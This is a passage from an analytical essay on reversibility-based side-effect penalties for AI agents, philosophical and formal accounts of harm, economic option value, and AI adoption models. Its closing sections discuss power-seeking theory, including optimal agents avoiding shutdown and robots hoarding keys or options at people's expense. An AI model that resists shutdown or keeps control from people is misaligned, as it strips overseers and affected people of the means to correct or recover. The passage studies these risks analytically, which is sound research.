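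Krakovna and colleagues point out that undiscounted unreachability penalizes only irreversible changes, while the discounted version also penalizes reversible ones. In this example, however, the discounted penalty of 0.10 reflects only delay, so the robot would incur the same penalty for moving an empty hoist.

Adding detail to the state would not solve this. The model already has different states for a patient in agony and a comfortable one, but unreachability depends only on whether, and how soon, the robot can get from one state to the other, not on what the patient goes through in between.

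If the robot leaves the patient in agony for a week, the undiscounted penalty is still 0 at every step, because the robot could still put the hoist back.

The theorem from Turner's group, that an agent loses little if it can soon go back, might seem to limit the damage. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a return within ten steps, the loss is at most about 10% of the maximum total. But the theorem assumes that every step is worth between 0 and 1. Suppose an ordinary step is worth 1 to the patient and a step of agony is worth −100. An undisturbed future is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and ten steps of agony reduce this by

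101 × (1 − 0.99^10) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 966

The loss is nearly ten times the value of the whole undisturbed future. A guaranteed return to the earlier state therefore limits the harm only if no single moment can be very bad, which depends on the patient, not on the robot's ability to return.

### Adding memory, time or the path

A designer could add the patient's experience to the state, such as a count of every minute of pain they have felt. No action can lower this count, so hurting the patient becomes irreversible. But a count of the minutes of music they have heard can't be lowered either, so if the state records every experience, playing the patient's favourite song is as irreversible as hurting them. The count then works like the clock in the earlier example. Recording only pain would let the robot play the song, but only because somebody has decided that pain is harmful and music is not.

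Penalising a robot for the memories it creates would miss pain that the patient doesn't remember, though this measure might seem more neutral because a memory is a lasting physical change in the brain. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes an experiment with mice that lacked one component of a brain receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them about as much as ordinary mice but did not impair their memory, so sedation and memory loss depend on partly different mechanisms. A robot that loses points for painful memories could avoid the penalty by giving the patient a drug that blocks memory, and the patient would still be in agony. If all memories count, the robot also loses points for a conversation the patient enjoyed.

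Discounting time more steeply makes a slow return more costly, as the table shows for four discount factors.

| γ_r | Hoist with patient in agony | Empty hoist | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |

For any discount factor above 0, the penalty for the agony is lower than the penalty for the cup, because 1 − γ_r^10 is less than 1. The first two columns are always equal. At a discount factor of 0.5, the robot treats almost anything that takes ten steps to restore as if it had destroyed it. A designer could use a steeper discount for states in which somebody is in pain, but the designer would first have to tell the robot which states those are.

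The designer could also penalize the whole path. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty already applies at every step, so in the discounted version the robot loses points for being ten steps from the starting state, then nine, and so on. For γ_r = 0.99, the total is

Σ (1 − 0.99^k) for k = 1 to 10 ≈ 0.53

Moving the empty hoist gives the same total, and crushing the cup incurs a penalty of 10 points over the same ten steps, so adding up the penalties widens the gap in the wrong direction.

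A stepwise baseline combined with a discounted measure also discourages the robot from ending the pain. Once the patient is in the hoist, doing nothing would leave them there, so the robot incurs no further penalty for waiting. Putting the hoist back counts as a change, and the robot is penalized for it. The same penalty discouraged the shopping agent from closing the front door.

For a path penalty to work, each state needs a weight for how bad it is:

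total harm = Σ c(s_t)

Here c(s_t) is the badness of the state at step t. If a step of agony has a weight of 100 and everything else about moving the hoist has a weight of 0, ten steps of agony add a penalty of 1,000. The designer can set the penalty for crushing the cup at 1, and the robot will crush it and leave the patient alone. But c is a list of harms with a weight for each, and designers hoped reversibility would let them avoid writing such a list. Once they have one, the return probability still helps the robot predict how long a bad state will last, provided the robot plans to return.

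### How philosophers treat harm that passes

According to the counterfactual comparative account, as Carlson (2018) states it, an event harms a person overall if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. In the hoist example, the patient has ten steps worth −100 each instead of 1 each. Recovery prevents further loss, but without discounting the patient is still worse off by 1,010.

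The words "on balance" matter for temporary harms, because a later benefit can outweigh them. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, likewise describes the counterfactual account as comparing how things go "on the whole". A painful operation that saves a patient's life therefore does no overall harm. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* discusses the objection that this makes it hard to see how anyone can harm a person while benefiting them. A surgeon who could have used an anaesthetic and didn't seems to have harmed the patient, even if the patient is glad to have had the operation. The account can count this as harm if we compare the operation with the same operation under anaesthetic, but then whether the surgeon did harm depends on which alternative we choose.

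A temporal account of harm compares a person's condition with what it was before. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) argues that this account is more plausible than the counterfactual one, and combines it with a non-comparative account, which counts being badly off as a harm in itself. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, Seana Shiffrin's non-comparative account treats harm as a condition that clashes severely with the person's will.

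The temporal account compares an outcome with an earlier state, like the starting-state baseline for side-effect penalties. The counterfactual account compares it with what would otherwise have happened, like the inaction baseline. Suppose a patient is already in pain, a nurse is about to relieve it, and the robot blocks the nurse's way for ten steps. Under a purely temporal account, the robot has not harmed the patient, who is no worse off than before. Under the counterfactual account it has, because the nurse would have relieved the pain. Under a non-comparative account, the pain is a harm whatever came before it.

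The debate is not settled. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) presents a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who calls counterfactual accounts dominant but argues against them. For the original hoist example, though, it matters little which account is right. The patient is worse off than before, worse off than they would have been, and badly off in absolute terms, so each account can count the agony as harm while it lasts. The fact that the patient will recover doesn't change this. (A temporal account would miss the agony if it compared only the moments before and after it.)

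### Formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a formula. In simplified notation, the expected harm of action a is

h(a) = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(a)) ]

where U(a) is how well the person fares after the action, and U(default) is how well the same person would have fared after a default action, such as giving no treatment. The maximum with 0 keeps benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others.

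Their example is a disease that kills half of those who have it if doctors do nothing. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 with the first treatment and also 0.8 with the second. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harms are

h(1) = 0

h(2) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

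Patients have a 20% chance of dying under either of two treatments. Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, but Treatment 2 kills a fifth of its patients, half of whom would have survived untreated. The treatments are equal under a reversibility rule because both carry the same risk of an irreversible death. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximize U − λh, where U is expected utility, h is expected harm, and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

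The same formula can rank the hoist and the cup correctly. If the default is to leave both alone, moving the hoist has a harm of 1,010, and the harm of crushing the cup is the small loss to its owner. But this works only if U covers the whole period. If U depends only on the patient's health at the end of the day, the two utilities for the hoist are equal and its harm is 0. If the designer measures the outcome only after the suffering has ended, the formula can leave out that suffering, just as unreachability does.

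*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome of an act with a default utility instead of a default action. Under its definition, an act harms a person if the outcome's utility is below the default and choosing that act over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The act does strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

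They apply this to a self-driving car that would hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. Being uninjured is worth 1 to Bob, the injury from the fence 0.5, and the likely worse injury from a collision 0. If the default is 1, the car harmed Bob, because steering into the fence caused the injury and 0.5 is below 1. Steering into the fence was not strict harm compared with doing nothing, which would have led to 0. It was strict harm compared with warning Bob, if he is right that he could have avoided both crashes after a warning.

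Whether Bob recovers affects these results only through the value assigned to his injury, here 0.5. An injury that heals in six weeks might be worth 0.9 and a permanent one 0.3, but both are below the default. Under this definition, an injury can therefore count as harm whether it is temporary or permanent.

It also covers cases in which something else would have caused the same harm. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. Under a simple counterfactual comparison, the heart attack did not harm him, because he would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and conclude that the heart attack harmed him. Suppose a robotaxi freezes for two hours, and a pile-up further along the road would have trapped its passenger for the same two hours. By the same reasoning, the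 robotaxi harmed the passenger, even though they are no worse off than they would have been.

Beckers and colleagues object that, under the formula of Richens and colleagues, an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm. Suppose the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and a doctor who does so prescribes a drug that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. The formula gives a harm of 0, but the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Comparing the outcome with a default utility avoids this problem, and that default can vary with context. For example, not tipping a waiter counts as harm if the default includes a tip, as it plausibly does in the United States, but not in countries where waiters don't expect one. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, but an engineer who wanted to avoid judgments about harm still has to make one when choosing the default.

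### Serious events in drug trials

Drug regulators need a rule that doctors can apply without assigning a utility to every outcome. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting*, the American rule for trials of investigational new drugs, lists the outcomes that make an adverse event "serious":

- death
- a life-threatening event, meaning one that puts the patient at immediate risk of death
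- a hospital admission or a longer hospital stay
- persistent or significant incapacity, or substantial disruption of normal life
- a birth defect

Doctors can also count as serious other important medical events that might need treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes, such as an allergic narrowing of the airways that requires intensive treatment at home. A patient who nearly suffocates after a dose and goes home the next day fully recovered has therefore had a serious adverse event. If the reaction was unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the company running the trial has to notify the regulator within seven days, the same deadline as for a death. But a mild reaction doesn't count as life-threatening merely because a more severe one could have killed the patient.

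The rule also covers some harms that no single case would reveal. Companies have to report serious events that are common anyway, such as known complications of the disease, if an analysis of the whole trial shows that they happen more often in patients taking the drug. This wouldn't help the owner of the cleaning robot much, because a thousand minor disturbances don't necessarily amount to one serious event. Brief, severe pain can also fall outside the list if it needs no treatment and doesn't disrupt the patient's life.

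A designer could write a similar list for a care robot, including pain that needs treatment and confinement beyond a set time. The list would cover a person's agony in a hoist even if the robot could return the hoist to its original position. Like the drug rule, it would depend on people who know which outcomes matter in that setting. But the robot would have to predict those outcomes before acting, whereas a drug company reports them afterwards.

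The European Union's AI Act treats temporary harm to health differently from temporary disruption of infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains which serious incidents providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report. Harm to health can include temporary impairment or a stay in hospital, much as in the drug rule, but a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversibility include lost records that nobody can reconstruct and equipment that takes years to replace. If a high-risk AI system had caused the Iberian blackout without destroying equipment or records, its provider would have had to report the deaths as harm to health, but the stranding of 35,000 passengers would not have counted as an infrastructure incident because the power came back.

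## What is it worth to keep an option open?

A harm people can undo is still a harm, but being able to go back also lets people act on what they learn later. Economists have tried to put a value on this since the 1960s. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod argued that people may value the option to use something, such as a park, even if they never use it. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) gives the standard example of someone who isn't sure they will ever visit Sequoia National Park but still has a selfish reason to support a tax for its upkeep, because they might want to go one day. Later economists traced this "option value" to people's dislike of risk, which makes it resemble an insurance premium.

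In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher described a different value, which comes from the chance to learn something before making an irreversible choice. This value exists even for people who don't mind risk.

### A valley to develop now or later

A planner can develop a valley now, or leave it alone for one period and then decide. Developing now gains 15 in the first period. After that, development is worth either plus 40 or minus 60, with equal odds, and the planner will know which by the second period. The loss might come from destroying a medicinal plant that grew nowhere else. We assume for now that nobody can restore the valley once it has been built on.

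Develop now: 15 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = 5

Wait and learn: ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20

Developing now is worth more than never developing, which is worth 0, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth four times as much as developing now, because a planner who waits will build only if the news is good. Waiting gives up the early gain of 15 but avoids an expected loss of 30.

Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain amounts with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect. The name now refers to the general result that, under certain conditions, the prospect of learning favours the choice that keeps more options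 open.

Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define it by comparing two planners who both leave the valley alone in the first period. One will learn the later payoff, θ, before deciding whether to build, and the other has to decide on the average:

QOV = E[max(0, θ)] − max(0, E[θ])

The 0 in each term is the payoff from leaving the valley alone. The first term is 20. The average later payoff is ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = −10, so the second planner never builds and the second term is 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 20. Quasi-option value can't be negative, because a planner with extra information can always ignore it and do as well as a planner without it.

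On this account, quasi-option value is the value of information given that the planner has waited. Once the planner has built, the same information is worth nothing, because no choice remains. The information is also worth less to a planner who hasn't committed to waiting. Without the information, that planner would build now and gain 5, so the information adds only 15.

Quasi-option value increases the early gain needed to justify immediate development. If the early gain is g, developing now is worth g − 10. A planner who ignores learning develops now if g is above 10, while one who accounts for it does so only if g is above 30.

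Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild perennial relative of corn found in Mexico. The plant is immune to several major corn viruses, and breeders might one day use it to develop a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit, and a 90% chance that developing the land would. On average, the future benefits of development were far larger, at $3.11 billion against $0.76 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so developing at once would be worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. The probabilities were chosen for illustration, but the example shows that waiting can have substantial value even when average future benefits clearly favour development.

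Their proof that learning never favours earlier development covers only the case where the planner must develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions about option value change if the planner can develop part of the land.

### Two option values

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the problem from the side of the firm in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which is a right to buy at a set price with no obligation to do so. Building the factory uses up the option. Economists call this approach real options, because the options concern physical investments and not shares. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes the Dixit-Pindyck value in a form that amounts to

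DPOV = max(develop now, wait and learn) − max(develop now, never develop)

For the valley, the Dixit-Pindyck value is max(5, 20) − max(5, 0) = 15. This is 5 less than the quasi-option value because the two measures use different baselines. Quasi-option value compares waiting with learning to waiting without learning, while the Dixit-Pindyck value compares a free choice of timing to a now-or-never offer. Given that offer, a planner would build and get 5.

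Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that the two values were equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005), Mensink and Requate found a flaw in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what delay is worth to someone who will learn nothing from it. In the valley, delay without learning replaces 5 with 0, so the pure postponement value is −5. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 20 gives the Dixit-Pindyck value of 15.

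*Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) showed that Fisher's claim holds in some cases. If the early gain from the valley were 9, developing now would be worth −1, and even a planner who expected to learn nothing would leave the valley undeveloped. Both option values would then be 20.

Either value leads to the right decision if the planner uses it correctly, but Traeger notes that quasi-option value is sometimes not enough on its own. If the good outcome is changed to 80 and the early gain to 25, developing now is worth 25 + 40 − 30 = 35 and the quasi-option value is 40 − 10 = 30, so comparing the two suggests building now. But a planner who waits and learns nothing could build later for an expected gain of 10, so waiting is worth 30 + 10 = 40, more than the 35 from developing now. Traeger calls the missing 10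 the simple option value, which is 0 in the original valley.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with firms' decisions to add capacity at Canadian copper mines. The theory explained the size and timing of these investments well, and the data were inconsistent with the simple rule of investing whenever the expected net value is positive. The firms were weighing their own profits, though, so this doesn't show that they waited as long as would have been best for everyone else.

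### If the planner can restore the valley

Now let the planner restore the valley at the start of the second period for a cost c of up to 60. After bad news, the planner pays c instead of losing 60, so developing now is worth

15 + ½ × 40 − ½ × c = 35 − c/2

Developing now is worth more than the 20 from waiting if the restoration cost c is below 30. If restoration is free, developing now is worth 35, because the planner collects the early gain and can still act on the news. A low restoration cost is therefore a reason to develop now.

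*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back, so the planner should develop now if reversibility is above 1/30. But this threshold depends on the rest of the problem. If the early gain were 5 instead of 15, developing now would be worth 25 − c/2, and c would have to be below 10, which means reversibility would have to be above 1/10.

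The calculation also assumes that restoration comes in time to prevent the whole loss. As with the patient in the hoist, what happens before restoration can matter as much as restoration. If people suffer 30 of the 60 in losses before anyone can restore the valley, the expected value drops by another 15, to 20 − c/2. Even if restoration is free, developing now is then only as good as waiting.

### When the irreversibility effect fails

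In 1980 Larry Epstein found a general condition under which the effect holds. It concerns how development today changes the value of the future, and how that change depends on the planner's beliefs. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, the change for the valley is

min(0, 40 − 100p)

The expression 40 − 100p is the average payoff from building later. When it is positive, the planner would have built later anyway, so building now leaves the second-period payoff unchanged, but when it is negative, building now commits the planner to that average loss. Epstein's condition holds because the graph of this change in payoff against p is concave (it bends downwards). At p = ½ the change is −10. Once the planner learns the truth, p will be 0 or 1 and the change 0 or −60, which averages −30. The prospect of learning therefore makes building now look worse by 20, which is the quasi-option value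 again. If restoration were free, the change would be 0 at every p, and learning would give no reason to wait.

Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they strongly prefer to consume about the same amount in every period.

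A village with 100 sacks of seed shows how this can happen. The villagers want to eat the same amount this year and next. Next year one of two crops will fail, and the other will return two sacks for each sack planted. If they can't find out before planting which will fail, they plant equal amounts of both and get back one sack for each one saved, so they eat 50 sacks now and save 50. If they will find out before planting, they can plant only the crop that will survive and get back two sacks for each one saved, so they eat about 67 now and save 33. The prospect of learning leads them to eat more seed now, even though eating it is irreversible.

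Waiting also has no advantage if the planner learns nothing from it. The valley would then be worth 0 to a planner who waited and 5 to one who built. If a study has probability q of settling the question, waiting is worth 20q, which is more than 5 only if q is above 1/4.

Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann assumed otherwise, which made sense for the corn, since breeders learn about a plant by studying it and not by building over it. But perhaps nobody can tell how development will affect the valley until some of it has happened. If developing a tenth of the valley reveals the answer, and gains and losses are proportional to the area, the value is

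1.5 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 6 = 18.5

The planner gets a tenth of the early gain, develops the rest of the valley after good news, and loses only 6 after bad news. This small irreversible step is worth much more than developing everything at once or leaving the valley alone. An agent that refused every irreversible act would never take this step.

Acting and waiting can also both have irreversible consequences. The OECD notes that money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to recover. The economist Charles Kolstad studied this problem in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours cutting emissions before all the facts are known, but money spent on equipment to cut emissions is also hard to recover, which favours waiting. The second effect was stronger in Kolstad's model. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar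 objection to the precautionary principle, arguing that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses.

In the valley, the only interested builder might leave for good unless the planner agrees today. If the builder is certain to leave, waiting is worth 0 and the planner should build. If there is a one-in-four chance that the builder will stay, waiting is worth 5, the same as building now. A rule that penalizes only physical changes to the valley would count the loss of the plant but not the loss of the builder.

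Keeping an option open can also take many decisions, because a single decision is enough to use it up. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* makes this point about social movements that repeatedly get the chance to become openly political. A movement with only a 2% chance of doing so each year has about an 87% chance of doing so within a century (1 − 0.98^100).

### How fast to adopt AI

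Economists have used the same reasoning to ask how quickly society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. For the case where the damage is large, their rule for adopting the technology in a sector is, in simplified form,

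extra output per year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The last term adds up all the future output and damage at stake. In the main example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. A sector should therefore switch at the start only if its extra output each year is more than 0.5% of what it would lose by being stuck.

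Society learns in this model simply because time passes. With these numbers, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40, so more sectors can safely switch over time. If damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because it increases the damage a disaster would do, and because it makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

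In this model, unregulated firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and the timescales depend heavily on uncertain inputs. They chose the 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less extreme harms. They also note that their main model leaves out the possibility that early adoption helps society learn.

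Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a two-period model around that possibility. If AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator finds out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the damage would be 3, and both periods count equally. Without learning, the regulator should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, μ, is below one third. If adoption is reversible and reveals any harm, its total value is

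(1 − 3μ) + (1 − μ) = 2 − 4μ

and the regulator should adopt AI whenever μ is below one half. Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, which needs no adoption. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimistic regulator is one who would adopt AI even with nothing to learn.

| Source of learning | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
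| Use in the real world | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Laboratory tests | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans's assumption gives the same pattern in the valley. If the planner develops a share x now and would discover a coming loss with probability x, the expected value is

15x + 20 − 30 × [x² + (1 − x)]

In the bad case, the planner either discovers the problem and stops at x, or misses it and develops the rest. (The formula holds for shares above one third, because a smaller share would give the planner too little evidence to develop the rest.) The best share is three quarters, worth about 6.9, compared with 5 for developing everything. If the early gain were 9, a planner with nothing to learn would leave the valley alone, but one who could learn this way should develop 65% of it. The same irreversibility can therefore make a planner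 bolder as well as more cautious.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This is good advice if small experiments reveal the important harms. But Gans notes that laboratory tests can miss harms that appear only once people change their behaviour, as might happen with a new social media algorithm. A small trial could miss these harms for the same reason.

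*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both use and the passage of time. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The regulator doesn't know everything the firm knows, and the firm may care less about harm or more about gains than society does. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping the technology's scale and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. At each point, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. The firm may stay below the cap if it expects to learn something, and this never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own path would.

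Other proposals call for testing before full commitment. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system at once or test it in a restricted setting, and then whether to release or withdraw it. They show that this can achieve the best outcome for society, while a tax on harm can't, because the regulator doesn't know what developers believe about the risks. For firms that buy AI, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats a small trial as a way to learn about the firm's own needs without paying the full cost of deployment. It counts a series of decisions as a real option only if the possible loss is limited and the firm still has a meaningful choice at the end. A trial that could itself cause a catastrophe would not meet the first condition.

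### What the return probability leaves out

In Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, the chance of being unable to go back is only one of four factors on the right-hand side. Option value in general also depends on more than this chance, as the variations on the valley example in the table show. Development is permanent in every row, so the return probability after building is 0.

| Version of the valley | Develop now | Wait | Quasi-option value |
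|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| All amounts a hundredth as large | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of the loss is one in ten | 45 | 36 | 6 |
| Nothing to learn by waiting | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty based only on the return probability would be the same in all four rows, even though the value of waiting varies widely among them and building is the right choice in the last two.

An intermediate return probability has the same problem. If restoration is free but works only with probability r, developing the original valley now is worth 5 + 30r, so it beats waiting when r is above 0.5. If the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, r would have to be above 0.95. A designer who sets one safety level for every act, like the δ in Moldovan and Abbeel's rule for exploring robots, will therefore be too strict about small losses or too lax about large ones.

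Option value also explains the difference between the cook's eggs and the office agent's photos better than reversibility does. Breaking the eggs and deleting the photos are both permanent. But the cook already knows what an omelette is worth and will learn little by keeping the eggs another day. The owner of the photos may well want them later, and keeping them only takes up some disk space.

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that AI systems designed to maximize expected value will commit too early because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. This is a fair criticism of a system that replaces uncertain payoffs with averages, as Henry's planners did. But the planner who waits for news about the valley is also maximizing expected value, using a calculation that includes the later choice and what the planner will know by then.

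For an agent that already does this, an extra penalty on irreversible acts counts the same consideration twice. When the chance of the loss is one in ten, developing now is worth 45 and waiting is worth 36. A penalty of 10 lowers the value of developing now to 35, so the agent wrongly waits. The penalty makes more sense for an agent that doesn't know the payoffs or can't foresee what people will learn, which is the usual situation for the agents these rules are meant to control. But then the designer has to judge how large the penalty should be, and can't do that from the return probability alone.

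The valley calculation also adds everyone's gains and losses together. The 40 might go to a construction company and the 60 might fall on the people who live in the valley. An agent that preserves options for its own later tasks may be protecting neither the company nor the residents.

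## Whose options stay open, the agent's or other people's?

A security robot locks a gate across a garden path while Ana is on the far side. The robot knows the code for the lock and Ana doesn't. Whether the act is reversible depends on who tries to undo it, so the return probability needs a label, i, for the person or machine that acts:

R_i(x; y) = max over π_i of P(N < ∞)

Here π_i ranges over the policies i could follow, while everyone else behaves as the model predicts. Let x be the garden with the gate locked and y the garden with the gate open. The robot can enter the code, so R_robot = 1. If the robot has driven off and won't come back, nothing Ana does will open the gate, so R_Ana = 0. A reversibility rule based on the robot's return probability therefore counts locking Ana in as fully reversible. *Be Considerate* points out that relative reachability and attainable utility have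 the same limitation.

The rule can also discourage helpful acts. Suppose the gate has a single key, and the robot could let Ana out by giving it to her. The robot can't be sure of getting the key back, so giving it to her would lower the robot's return probability, which the rule discourages.

Software agents can cause the same problem without a physical gate. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that repeatedly reserves scarce meeting rooms. Such an assistant could release a room at any time, but the colleagues who need it may have no way to make the assistant do so.

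### What a person needs in order to recover

Recoverability is a person's ability to get back to an acceptable position, with the means and time that person has. For Ana, it has five requirements:

- She finds out that the gate is locked.
- She has the authority to open it, or to tell somebody else to.
- She has the means, such as a code, a ladder or a phone.
- She has enough time before the delay harms her.
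- She can do all this without the robot's cooperation.

Any one of these requirements can fail while the others are met. If the robot locks the gate at night, Ana may discover it only when she is running from a fire. A locksmith who takes an hour is no use if she needs her medicine in ten minutes. The last requirement matters because the fault that made the robot lock her in may also stop it from letting her out.

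If each of the five requirements has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, Ana's chance of recovering is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The robot's own return probability is still 1.

A person can reach an acceptable position without returning to the earlier state. If Ana can leave by a second gate nearby, she can recover completely even if nobody reopens the first. Recoverability can therefore be higher than the return probability as well as lower. It is also harder to estimate, because the robot has to predict how the lock works and also what Ana will notice, what others will let her do and what she can afford.

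Defining a return probability for Ana does not capture all this. Suppose the robot opens the gate every day at noon and ignores anything she says. She can certainly get out, so R_Ana = 1, but she has no say in when. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can stay reachable entirely because of what others do, so they measure how much a person's own actions affect what happens next.

### Keeping options open can mean keeping power

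An agent that loses points when its own options shrink has a reason to keep the code to itself, stay near a charger and prevent anyone from switching it off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents with ordinary rewards can have the same incentive. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

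POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the agent's attainable utility for reward function R, with discount factor γ. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its state, for instance because it is switched off, has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay in its state or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

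A small example shows how the argument about shutdown works. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With a thousand states, the best policy would avoid it in 999 of every 1,000 assignments.

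More generally, if the lasting outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. The theorem assumes this symmetry between outcomes, a finite number of states, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

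Keeping options open can be useful. Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the agent's options. Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown for the same reason. But this tendency barely protects Ana. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent's power, like its attainable utility, changes little if the agent can quickly go back. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, locking a gate that the robot can unlock in one step changes the robot's power by at most 0.01, even if Ana is stuck for a week.

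Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Trained agents, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal. In one of their examples, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Their method gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards. They also had no formal account of when an agent gains power by taking it from others, though they conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

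Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity needs the stronger premise that agents will pursue power to that extreme, which Thorstad finds the leading arguments don't establish. As evidence that models can weigh competing aims, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research, even when told to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since the models in Pochampally's tests were less cautious when carrying out tasks than when judging them.

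*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important kernel of truth in the idea that they will, but argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A garden robot will have no such chance, but agent-centred reversibility rules have a smaller problem that doesn't depend on the theorem. A designer who penalises a robot for losing its own options makes keeping them part of its goal, so even a robot of limited ability may hold on to the only key.

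### Preserving the agent's future tasks

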